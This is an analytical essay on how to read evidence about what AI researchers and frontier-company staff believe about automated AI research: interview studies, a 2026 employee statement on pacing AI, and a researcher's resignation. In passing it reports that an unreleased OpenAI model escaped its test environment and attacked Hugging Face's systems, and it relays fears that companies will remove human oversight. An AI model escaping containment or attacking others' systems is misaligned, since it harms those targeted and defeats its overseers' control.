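A red line is a threshold that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments if an AI system crossed it. Participants were split on whether red lines are a good idea, and even supporters saw problems. A precise threshold is easy to enforce but may miss the danger. For instance, if a government banned models that exceed a certain benchmark score, a company might automate its research with a model that scores slightly lower. A vague threshold such as "autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger better, but nobody could say exactly when a company had crossed it. One frontier researcher thought verifying compliance would be "a nightmare".

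They also worried that a red line could be drawn too early and block useful work, or too late to be useful. The best argument for red lines came from a former frontier researcher, who called them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A crude rule doesn't adapt well to circumstances, but it leaves no room to negotiate exceptions.

Almost all participants favoured some form of transparency, such as compulsory reports on how far a company has automated its research, or more outside knowledge of the models it uses internally. Those who preferred transparency to red lines tended to say that nobody knows how the technology will develop. A frontier researcher suspected that any threshold chosen now would look "pretty silly" later.

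Field and colleagues identify only five participants who clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds, and someone can want both reports and red lines, so the study doesn't show that researchers reject limits. Reporting would also burden an AI company much less than a ban, so its employees' support for reporting is not very surprising.

### Talking about it at work

Every participant at a frontier company described regular discussions at work about AI improving itself. One said that leaders themselves raise worries about this and encourage staff to think about them. According to Field, participants said the discussions regularly reach lead researchers and chief executives.

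Academics gave a very different account. One doctoral student doubted that most AI researchers think about the problem at all, and another warned that raising it could make an academic look like a crackpot. A participant who compared the two settings said that people at universities fear losing funding over it. Part of the reason is that the field spent decades making grand promises that came to nothing. Peer review also rewards finding faults, and one professor said that "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough".

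Because of these customs, what researchers say in ordinary conversation is a poor guide to what they believe. Members of a university department may never discuss an intelligence explosion because they think it impossible, or because nobody wants to be the first to mention it. Company staff may discuss it constantly because their managers do.

Participants explained the divide in three ways: believers join the companies, insiders have watched progress beat expectations, and companies exaggerate for investors. The interviews cannot distinguish between these explanations, but the four former employees provide a limited test because they had the insiders' experience and no longer receive a salary from the companies. If experience alone explained the divide, they should have agreed with current staff that the path to automated research is clear, but their views were mixed. But there were only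 four of them, and they may have left because they had doubts, or their experience may be out of date.

Field and colleagues call the divide a "schism", which seems too strong. Only five participants did not rank automated AI research among the worst risks, so at least four of the nine academics did. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and a frontier researcher expected change to be much more gradual than people imagine. The subject is also becoming more respectable. Field notes that ICLR, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, hosted a workshop on recursive self-improvement in 2026.

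### The goal and the race

None of the 14 questions was about whether superintelligence is worth building. The closest evidence is Field's description of how participants imagined the period after full automation. Pessimists argued that once removing human oversight improves the results, companies will have a strong incentive to remove it, and people will lose control of AI development. Optimists thought that people could still set the goals and enjoy faster science and better medicine. Field does not report how many participants held each view. A pessimist might still want her own company to build superintelligence first, so these predictions don't show who thinks it should be built.

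The interviews contain a little more about racing, though again participants weren't asked about it directly. In six transcripts, participants worried that the first company or country to automate AI research could pull so far ahead that nobody would catch up. In the later post, Field writes that six interviewees "expected" a winner-take-all dynamic, which is a stronger claim, since people often worry about things they think unlikely. In three transcripts, participants mentioned commercial pressure to use such systems quickly, at the expense of safety.

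A professor from China questioned whether all the supposed competitors are in the same race, saying that Chinese AI companies focus on applications and "just want to use AI to make some money". If so, an American company hurrying to build superintelligence before China may be racing against companies that aren't trying to build it. One person's impression from 2025 can't establish this, but a questionnaire about American policy would probably never have uncovered such a claim.

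### How a conversation becomes a number

To count opinions, researchers have to sort what people said into categories, which is called coding. Field drew the themes from the transcripts rather than from a fixed list. This allows unexpected ideas to emerge, but it also means that one person chose the themes and had the main say in where they occurred.

Field used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to help assign participants to categories. In a sample prompt, Claude had to find every passage about whether companies would release AI systems that can do research, then choose between four codes (no clear position, internal use, uncertain or conditional, and public release). It also had to supply word-for-word quotations and label the position as explicit or implied.

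If a participant says that companies will "probably hold the best one back for a while, then sell it", one reader might code the answer as internal use, another as conditional, and a third as public release, and each could defend that choice.

A second coder, working independently, would show how often this happens. Suppose that two people each sort the 25 transcripts and each decide that 20 participants see a severe risk. They agree on 18 of those 20 and on three of the others, so they agree on 21 transcripts, or 84%. That sounds good, but two coders who assigned the labels at random in the same proportions would agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

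κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement. The two coders' kappa is only 0.5, even though both would report "20 of 25". They could discuss the transcripts they disagreed on and clarify the definitions.

Field and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check agreement between coders, and their results suggest that a check would have helped. They write that only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could achieve recursive self-improvement, but also that all but one acknowledged the possibility of autonomous improvement. They report doubts about explosive growth in 16 transcripts, and Field later describes 16 participants as sceptical of positive feedback. These doubts are different, because someone who expects *r* to be below 1 in the model by Chan and colleagues believes in positive feedback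 but rejects explosive growth.

Using Claude raises further problems, since some of the participants came from Anthropic, the company that trained it. There is no evidence that Claude favoured their views, but Anthropic often warns about automated AI research, so Claude might read an ambiguous remark as a warning. The consent script also didn't mention that an AI model would process the transcripts. A researcher at a rival company might reasonably have wanted to know that her opinions, even anonymised, would go to a competitor's model.

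Another problem is that the sample prompt told Claude whether each participant came from a frontier company, a university or somewhere else. One of the study's main findings is that these groups think differently. A coder, human or model, who knows the speaker's employer may interpret unclear remarks as the views they expect from that group, which would exaggerate the difference.

Claude is a reasonable assistant for such work, particularly because the quotations let a person check each decision, but it should not replace a second human coder. The 25 interviews contain 17 to 25 hours of talk, and someone could read and code the transcripts in a week or two. Running the same prompt on models from other companies, with the employer removed, would be an easy extra check, although models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. All this would have to happen before Field deletes the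 transcripts, as the consent script promises.

### What 25 people can show

Even perfect coding would leave a lot of uncertainty about how many researchers share these views. For small samples, statisticians often use the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is the share in the sample, *n* is the number of people, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.8 and *n* = 25, the interval is 0.76 ± 0.15, or about 61% to 91%. This range would apply if the 25 people had been drawn at random from all the relevant researchers. Field and colleagues chose whom to invite, and most invitees did not take part, so the true share could lie outside the range.

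The sample of current insiders is smaller still, at seven people, so each person accounts for 14 percentage points. Even if all seven agree, the Wilson interval runs from 65% to 100%.

Others have nonetheless begun to cite the headline figure of 20 out of 25. Lermen (2026) cites it after warning that public statements from AI companies need context. Anonymous interviews are a useful check on company announcements because no press officer has approved them. But 11 of the 25 interviewees were current or former staff of frontier AI companies, so the check is only partly independent.

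Interviews are much better at finding out which views exist. If one researcher in ten holds a view, the chance that at least one of 25 randomly chosen researchers holds it is

1 − 0.9²⁵ ≈ 0.93

So a study of this size would probably include most views that aren't rare, but it couldn't measure how common they are. With only seven people, the chance falls to 52%, and many insiders' opinions could easily be missing.

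Interviews also show what people mean by their words. If a survey asked when AI will "automate AI research", some respondents would take that to mean writing code, and others choosing which experiments to run. Field's participants made that distinction repeatedly, and a survey designer who had read their answers would ask about the two separately. Outsiders can also test the reasons participants give, though they can't check how worried a participant is. METR, for example, can measure whether AI systems are handling longer tasks.

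### Two earlier studies

Owen (2024) held hour-long interviews with eight researchers for *Automation of AI R&D*, recruiting them through publications, existing contacts and referrals. Three of the eight worked, or had recently worked, at large industry laboratories. Owen worked at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, and the UK government's AI Safety Institute paid for the research.

Owen first asked the researchers about their daily work. They described quick but crucial decisions about what to study, followed by long stretches of programming and debugging. They all expected automation over the next five years to concentrate on the programming. Two thought that AI agents would turn plain-language instructions into working experiments, which might automate half or more of their work. Two others expected only modest help, and one of them called a productivity gain of 20% to 50% very optimistic.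 The other four were in between. The researchers mostly agreed about which problems were hard but disagreed about when AI would solve them.

So far the optimists look closer to the truth, at least about programming. According to Field, Anthropic says its engineers write eight times as many lines of code as they would without AI tools, though it doubts that this makes them eight times as productive.

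*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (Forethought, 2025) is based on interviews that Jared Leibowich and two co-authors conducted in March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked what would follow from full automation, in a scenario where 30 digital copies replace each employee and each copy thinks 30 times as fast as a person. The company would have 900 times as much mental labour, but the participants estimated that progress would be only about 2 to 20 times faster. Most thought the copies would end up waiting for computers to finish their experiments.

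The top of that range comes from one person, who thought that 60 years of progress might take three. Without that answer, the highest estimate is tenfold. The answers may not have been fully independent either. One participant had apparently been told what the others thought, and was "glad to hear" that they expected computing power to be a bottleneck, because an intelligence explosion driven by software alone "just sounds terrifying". The interviewers found all five people through their professional networks, and warn that the sample best represents researchers who expect fairly fast progress.

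The three studies asked different questions, so comparing their answers would not reveal even a sharp change in opinion between 2024 and 2025. Owen asked what AI would automate, Leibowich and co-authors asked how much faster a fully automated company would move, and Field asked mainly about dangers and remedies.

### What has happened since

All 25 of Field's interviews took place before the events of 2026. In July an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and attacked another company's systems. More than a thousand employees of frontier companies signed a statement asking for tools to control the pace of automated AI research. The US government temporarily suspended access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. Field's August 2026 post describes these events but draws on the same interviews, so it doesn't show whether the participants have changed their minds. Field, however,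 says the case for concern now seems "harder to dismiss" than it did at the start.

Field also writes that AI has passed some of the participants' milestones since the interviews. One example, top performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, cannot count as later confirmation because a participant had already mentioned it as a recent result. A better example is a system built by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that changes its own training code, trains a model, decides whether to keep the change, and starts again.

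The prediction that companies would keep their best models to themselves is harder to assess. As a precedent, Field cites the six months OpenAI spent on safety work before the public knew of GPT-4. But OpenAI did release GPT-4, and delaying a release for testing is different from keeping a model for internal research.

More recent evidence comes from an Axios report of 24 November 2026, relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, which draws on more than two dozen anonymous sources familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. Many employees there reportedly no longer believe that the companies can safely release their most capable internal models, and some of the debate is about whether to train new ones at all. If the report is right, companies may indeed keep their best models private, but because of safety concerns rather than the competitive reasons that Field's participants emphasised. Axios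 had about as many sources as Field had participants, but reporters look for people who know about a particular dispute. "Many" could also mean 50 employees or 1,000.

Employers sometimes publish anonymous remarks too. Olson's *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?* quotes an engineer from a post that Anthropic published in June 2026. The engineer said that on days when everything works, "I can't help but think nothing I do matters". Anthropic chose to publish this remark, which also shows customers how capable its product is, though the engineer's unhappiness may be entirely real.

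Field wants the US government to run a permanent programme of anonymous interviews with researchers at the leading companies, separate from what the companies say in public. Interviewers who asked the same people the same questions every few months could detect the changes of mind that existing studies miss. Researchers might be reluctant to speak candidly, because Field also wants Congress to question chief executives and senior researchers under oath. They would need to trust that what they told a government interviewer in private would not be used to question them at a public hearing.

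## Statements signed by employees: what a signature shows

Field interviewed only seven current employees of frontier AI companies. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 people, nearly all of them employees of such companies, supported a public statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and 867 of them gave their names. No interviewer has heard from nearly as many insiders. But people can only accept or refuse a fixed text, so its exact wording matters a great deal.

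### The argument and the request

The signatories begin by saying they hope AI will make the future much better, but that this isn't guaranteed. They then say that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research. Someone who thinks the companies are wrong could still honestly sign that sentence, because it only describes what the companies believe. Finally, the signatories warn that nobody can predict exactly how much automation would speed up progress, but AI's abilities might grow so fast that people could no longer understand or control the systems.

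The signatories also argue that companies, governments and the public may need a way to buy time to deal with new risks and improve security and oversight. They say competition discourages every company and every country from slowing down alone, and nobody has the technical methods or the institutions to set a pace for all of them. Their single request is that the US government support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". One such tool might let American inspectors confirm that a Chinese company had stopped a large training run, and let Chinese inspectors check a company in California in the same way.

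Signatories accept that rivalry keeps companies and countries from slowing down, but they commit themselves to almost no view on the goal of building superintelligence. The statement doesn't use the word "superintelligence", and its phrase "to realize AI's potential" presupposes that development will continue.

The statement supports having a way to slow down, but its signatories did not ask any company to slow down now or pause later. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said that they "don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They also did not endorse any probability of catastrophe. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who both put the risk of extinction above 10%, signed the statement, as did Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta who thinks good outcomes are most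 likely.

Some reports described the request inaccurately. CNN's Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, wrote that top staff had urged the government to slow AI development. Senator Bernie Sanders, writing to the heads of AI companies, said the request was for "a pause button". His description is closer, because having the option to pause doesn't mean using it, but pacing also covers much milder measures than a pause.

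### Who organised it and who signed

Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Allwork.Space's *More Than 1,100 Tech Workers Urge U.S. To Back Global Effort* (2026) describes their role only as support. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company had also helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

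OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the finished text, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). Meta declined to comment, and Google had not replied when Gold published.

The number of signatories rose by about 14% in two days, so a count is not much use without a date. It was 1,134 on 28 July and 1,224 on 29 July, and Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* gave it as more than 1,290 around 30 July.

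The most detailed record is a copy of the first day's list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a page on the code-sharing site GitHub. It contains 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories. Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The other 18 were mostly from smaller AI companies such as Thinking Machines. About three quarters of the signatories worked for a company that had publicly agreed with them.

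Nolan, Gold and Axios do not explain how the organisers checked that people worked where they claimed to. This matters most for the quarter of signatories who are anonymous, because outsiders can look up the named ones. An OpenAI employee known online as Roon reports signing with a real name, which the organisers replaced with the pseudonym because they thought it was "cooler". Editing one well-known entry does not show that they verified the many obscure ones. The organisers also interpreted "frontier AI company" broadly, since the list includes a researcher at EleutherAI, a nonprofit.

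"Employees" is also a broad word. The signers include Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Nicholas Joseph, who leads Anthropic's work on pretraining, the stage that produces the base models behind Claude. They would have to change their own work if the world ever slowed AI down. The list also includes recruiters, account executives and a content producer, who are insiders but can't tell us much about how close the companies are to automating research.

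### From signatures to shares

The letter has more than a thousand signatures, but the companies are large. On the day it was published, Andrew Trask looked up how many people LinkedIn listed as working at three of them. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces his figures. The table shows the first day's signatories as a share of Trask's headcounts.

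| Company | Signatories, 28 July | Headcount on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 5,567 | 9.6% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 10,473 | 3.2% |
| Google | 191 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Trask's own percentages are slightly higher for Anthropic and OpenAI. He counted by searching the web page for each company's name, which also finds mentions in job titles and comments.

The Google figure is the least reliable because its headcount seems to cover only Google DeepMind, while the signatories include people from other parts of Google, such as a security officer in its cloud business. Google as a whole employs well over 100,000 people, so the share of all Google employees would be below 0.2%. Neither figure is very useful without knowing how many of the 191 signatories work at Google DeepMind.

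None of these percentages is the share of staff who agree with the statement. If nobody signs without agreeing, then

share who signed = *a* × *s*,

where *a* is the share of staff who agree and *s* is the share of those people who heard about the statement and were willing to sign. If every employee who agreed had signed, *s* would be 1, and *a* would be 9.6% at Anthropic. If only a quarter of them had signed, *a* would be about 38%. The signatures therefore set a minimum for agreement but say nothing about the maximum.

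Even the minimum level of support that signatures show is a little doubtful, because some people may sign without fully agreeing. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his signature a "conflicted endorsement", since he distrusts what any government might do with such powerful technology. Others may have signed because their chief executive had signed or their whole team was signing.

Non-response is a bigger problem for a signed statement than for a questionnaire, where people who disagree can say so. *Pacing the Frontier* had no option to sign against it. An employee who didn't sign may have thought the request foolish or too weak, been on holiday, or never heard of it.

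Anthropic's staff could have signed at three times the rate of OpenAI's even if they were no more likely to agree with the statement. Suppose that 40% agreed at each company, and that 24% of those people signed at Anthropic and 8% at OpenAI. The table would look the same. A difference of that size could easily come from how the statement spread. At Anthropic, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several other co-founders signed on the first day, so nobody there could have missed what the leadership thought. At OpenAI, Altman was supportive but was not among the leading signatories.

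The share of employees who sign also depends on the mix of staff. If researchers are more willing to sign than salespeople, a company with a large sales force will have a lower share of signers even if its researchers hold the same views as researchers at other companies. thezvi thinks the organisers concentrated on prominent staff, and that far more than 4% of the most prominent signed.

Fear of consequences is harder to measure, but the anonymous signatures are some evidence of it. On akrolsmir's copy, about a third of Google's signatories withheld their names, compared with roughly a quarter of Anthropic's and under a fifth of OpenAI's and Meta's. If people mainly hid from their employers, anonymity should have been rarest at OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that endorsed the statement. The figures for Google and OpenAI fit this pattern, but those for Anthropic and Meta do not.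 Perhaps nervous employees at Meta didn't sign, or some of Anthropic's wanted to avoid abuse from strangers online. thezvi noticed that xAI was conspicuously missing. Its staff may disagree with the statement, they may have been afraid to sign, or nobody there may have passed it on.

### What the comments add

Signatories could also explain themselves in public comments, and 70 had done so by the end of the first day. Researchers can code these comments like interview transcripts. A comment counts as addressing the race if its writer names racing or competition, between companies or countries, as a danger or as an obstacle to slowing down. A call for international cooperation isn't enough. A comment counts as addressing the goal of superintelligence only if its writer judges whether anyone should build AI that surpasses people.

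By these rules, 17 of the 70 comments are about the race and two are about the goal. Nobody has coded the comments a second time, and a few are borderline. For example, Alex Cloud of Anthropic doubts that competition alone will produce a solution, but he doesn't quite call competition a danger. A second coder might reasonably count 15 to 22 comments about the race.

Some of the 17 are blunt. Leo Gao of OpenAI writes of a "deadly race" that no participant will quit on its own. Swante Scholz worries that his own company, Google, is contributing to race dynamics that make catastrophe more likely. Alex Zhao of OpenAI thinks American companies could coordinate fairly easily and is much more afraid of an arms race with China.

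Signatories have different views about what to do. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wants the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advance. Grace Atwood of Anthropic says that by slowing down she means moving more research and development to safety, not doing less of it. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, fears every future he can foresee unless a slowdown is negotiated soon. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic doesn't think the current pace is dangerous yet, and Dawn Song, a vice-president at Meta, says the world may never need to use the tools.

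Only two of the official comments address the goal of building superintelligence, and both are hostile or close to it. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, calls it "insane and suicidal" to build things smarter than humans when nobody knows how to control them. Micah Carroll of OpenAI says that we may soon want an indefinite ban on AI development. About a dozen other commenters mention the benefits of AI in general. No official comment is enthusiastic about superintelligence itself, but Vie McCoy of OpenAI, who also signed, wrote elsewhere of hoping for a galaxy shared with many superintelligences and promised to fight any permanent pause. McCoy and Edwards-Appell signed the same statement, so a signature alone doesn't show what someone thinks about building superintelligence.

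Only 6% of the signatories left a comment on the first day, and those who did probably care more about the subject than the rest. Nearly all of them also used their own names, and their managers could read what they wrote. The comments show how much people who signed the same text can disagree, but the proportions can't be applied to the other 94%, let alone to colleagues who never signed.

### How supporters and critics interpret it

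Supporters think the statement made a widespread private worry visible. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that it helps create "common knowledge", meaning that people know something and know that others know it too. For example, half the engineers at two rival companies might welcome a joint slowdown while each believes that hardly any colleagues agree. They would all keep quiet, and their silence would reinforce that mistaken belief. A public list of names can correct it without changing anyone's mind about AI. Tyler Johnston, founder of a watchdog group called the Midas Project, told Nolan that agreement between such bitter rivals was striking.

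thezvi goes further and says that the letter shows that many employees are "terrified" of what might happen next. Some certainly are. An anonymous Anthropic employee used nearly the same word, and wrote that staff there debate whether AI will advance itself beyond human control in two years or in four. But only four of the 70 commenters describe themselves as afraid, scared or terrified, and the text itself requires no more than the belief that preparing is sensible. Timing may have helped as well. The statement appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, and nobody knows how many people would have signed in June.

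Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, thinks the statement's wording is much too mild. In a commentary reproduced by thezvi, he says that experts disagree about whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or more than 90%. He argues that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would begin a joint statement by praising the commutes it might allow. He also objects to the phrase "emerging risks", because a signatory might mean that machines could replace humanity, while a politician might think it means that models sometimes break out of their test environments. Soares would have asked for an option to "stop" before automated research runs out of control.

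thezvi replies that the ambiguity is deliberate and that "stop" would have cost a lot of signatures. That is probably true, and as a way of winning political support it may have been the right choice. As a source of evidence about opinion, though, the statement paid for its length with its meaning. When a phrase has a mild and an alarming interpretation, a signature is evidence only of the mild one. Readers who want to know who holds the alarming view have to look at the comments, or ask.

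A second complaint is that the statement was safe to sign. This seems largely right for staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, since both companies endorsed it and OpenAI helped write it. The signatories also asked nothing of their employers. Schulman wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, but he said this in his comment, and the request doesn't include it. Staff at Google and Meta took more risk because they signed without knowing whether their companies would approve.

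Critics also suspect that pacing would favor the companies already in front. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that Amodei's plans for regulation would burden newcomers with costs that only large, established companies could afford. The article is about an essay he published in September, not the July statement, whose signatories proposed no particular regulation. But the same worry applies to some of the measures the statement might lead to. An expensive inspection system covering every AI company would protect the leaders, while a limit on only the most advanced models would hold them back and let others catch up.

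Several signatories share the concern. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines writes that many proposals for a slowdown would put AI in the hands of a few, and says he signed so that people could design something better before a crisis. His comment is a good reason not to treat the signatures of over a thousand employees as a lobbying campaign for their companies, though it doesn't settle what the executives want.

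### Earlier statements

Insiders had signed public statements before, and comparing them suggests how support changes with what signers are asked to support. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published the extinction statement in May 2023. In June 2024, a group of current and former employees published a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on dangerous technologies, called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The table ranks the statements by how much they would restrict AI development.

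| Statement | What signatories endorsed | Support inside frontier companies |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk, 2023 | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and many staff |
| Right to warn, 2024 | Companies should let staff criticise them and report risks without retaliation | 13 people, five of them current employees |
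| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | The US government should support work on tools for pacing AI | 1,134 signatories on the first day |
| Superintelligence, 2025 | Nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | None of the three chief executives, and apparently few current staff |

More than 100,000 people signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but it got very little support from the people who would have had to obey the prohibition. It is the only one of the four statements that takes a clear position on whether to build superintelligence. Insiders have readily agreed that AI could be dangerous and that the world should prepare to slow it down, but far fewer have publicly asked anyone to stop building superintelligence.

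Stronger requests do not always get less support. The 2024 letter had the fewest signatures of the four, although its signatories did not ask for AI to slow down. They criticised their employers and asked them to give up, among other things, agreements that stopped former staff from speaking. Four of the five current employees who signed withheld their names, compared with about a quarter of signatories in July 2026. Support may depend as much on who would have to give something up as on how far a request would restrict AI.

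Three people who signed the 2024 letter also signed *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026. Neel Nanda was still at Google, while William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, who had left OpenAI before the 2024 letter, are now listed under Anthropic.

The comparison can't prove that insiders oppose a prohibition. The Future of Life Institute sought support from scientists, politicians, religious leaders and celebrities, while the organisers of *Pacing the Frontier* approached company staff, with help from one of the companies. AI also improved greatly between October 2025 and July 2026, and someone who would have refused to sign anything in the autumn might have changed their mind after the attack on Hugging Face. To separate the effect of the request from these other differences, a researcher would have to show randomly chosen employees different requests in the same week and promise them anonymity.

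A signature on a mild request also doesn't show how far the signatory would eventually go. In July, Amodei signed a statement supporting the option of slowing down. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he was calling for companies to actually slow down.

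## Testimony and resignations: what individuals say in their own names

People who resign publicly or talk on camera can choose their own words and be as specific as they like, unlike those who sign a joint statement. But each account gives only one person's view, and outsiders hear only from those who decided to speak.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had done pretraining research for three years, nearly all of it at OpenAI. According to RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*, he had moved to Anthropic earlier in the year because of its reputation for taking safety more seriously.

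He told Axios that he worked at Anthropic for four months (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). In *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), the blogger paddo cites a report that the whistleblower joined only in July, and critics who say he lasted six weeks.

Coxon wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic are both acting irresponsibly and "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He said many people at OpenAI have not grasped what is at stake for civilisation. People at Anthropic have, he said, but they think nobody else will act responsibly, so they must build superintelligence first. He also wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" their work could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound measured in the press admit in private that they are afraid.

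As a pretraining researcher, Coxon could see for himself how fast models improve, and he could compare two companies, though he knew one of them far better. His account of what executives fear in private is second-hand, and he named no executives. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he worried about the future because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". His charge of irresponsibility is therefore a judgment on the decision to race at all, not a report of a particular breach.

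In posts quoted by Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026), Coxon calls entering the "endgame" a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch from a private company's Slack, the chat program its staff use. He adds that anyone who rushes alignment should be extraordinarily confident that no better path exists. He did not write that nobody should ever build superintelligence, and a reader could agree with all of his claims and still want it built later, on someone else's authority.

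He was more specific about the race. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, which prints all seven of his posts in Turkish, includes one saying that warnings such as the attack on Hugging Face had made it easier for American companies to agree on a pace. He was less optimistic about preventing a global race, which he said might take a temporary ban on improving models. He told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and about China, which helped people justify continuing. This is useful first-hand evidence, but it is one person's impression of a few months.

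### What his colleagues confirmed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, answered the same night. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, and "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as saying he thought Anthropic was trying its best, but that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. In a follow-up post he called the risk from present models low but said he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement.

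Hubinger confirmed less than many headlines implied. He agreed that his colleagues' fear of extinction is sincere, but his description of Anthropic as "trying its best" is hard to reconcile with Coxon's claim that the company is not acting responsibly. Coxon also wrote about the end of the decade, roughly four years away, while Hubinger's estimate covers the years to 2036. Someone who expected no catastrophe before 2031 could agree with Hubinger's estimate and still think Coxon's date far too early.

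Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within a few years, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said that existing methods can nudge AI systems towards better behaviour but cannot robustly align them. He described the plan, "insofar as there is a plan", as making AI systems good enough at alignment training to align their successors better than people can align today's models.

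Anthropic could test his remark about seniority by polling its staff. If he is right, senior people may worry more because they know more, or because people who were already worried about AI joined the company earlier and so had longer to be promoted.

A third safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). Within days, Dario Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, according to paddo.

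Lichtenberg, Axios and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quote no current Anthropic employee who rejected Coxon's account. That doesn't mean the whole staff agreed. Hubinger, Marks and Benton all work on safety, at a company with more than 5,000 people on LinkedIn. An engineer who thought the account exaggerated would have had to contradict a post with over 100 million views and, before the end of the week, the chief executive as well.

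People outside Anthropic expressed doubts more readily. Hours before Coxon resigned, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wrote that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast, and that he was "honestly not sure" (quoted in Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings*, 2026). Amjad Masad, who runs Replit, a company that uses Anthropic's models to help customers write software, says in Olson's column that the intelligence explosion isn't "as real as they think" and that bottlenecks will take years to clear. The security experts in Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* want tighter oversight because of incidents that have already happened, but see no cause for panic. These objections deserve to be judged on their merits, although Masad, as a customer, may not have seen the unreleased models that worry the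 insiders.

By 13 September Coxon's first post had 169 million views. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", he got 6.1 million. paddo thinks the replies from current staff explain the difference. Lichtenberg gives more weight to timing, because the American public had turned against data centres earlier in the year. He also suspects an availability cascade, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for people finding a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the view count isn't evidence for or against what Coxon wrote.

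The replies to Coxon's thread are better evidence of what developers think than its view count. Hubinger and Marks had both signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July, six weeks before Coxon posted. His thread may have prompted them to speak, but it can't have been what first made them worry.

### The interviews at frominside.ai

After Coxon resigned, the nonprofit Palisade Research published filmed interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic at frominside.ai. According to SMARTmania, the organisers say on the site that they have released 12 of the 22 interviews they recorded. They approached people they knew, and most of those who agreed had something they wanted to say.

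Palisade Research, which made the interview series, has its own position on AI risk. It says its mission is to help people avoid permanent disempowerment by AI agents, and on the interview site it broadly agrees with Coxon. In *Help keep AI under human control*, Palisade says that it supports people who explain AI risk to the public, and that it helped Nate Soares prepare for interviews about his book. Its executive director, Jeffrey Ladish, who helped build Anthropic's information security programme, is also one of the speakers and explains in the series why he left Anthropic.

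Palisade has not released ten of its 22 interviews. If all 12 published speakers feared extinction, the share among the 22 could be anything from 55% to 100%. Releasing the rest would show the actual share, but Palisade would still have filmed only people it knew.

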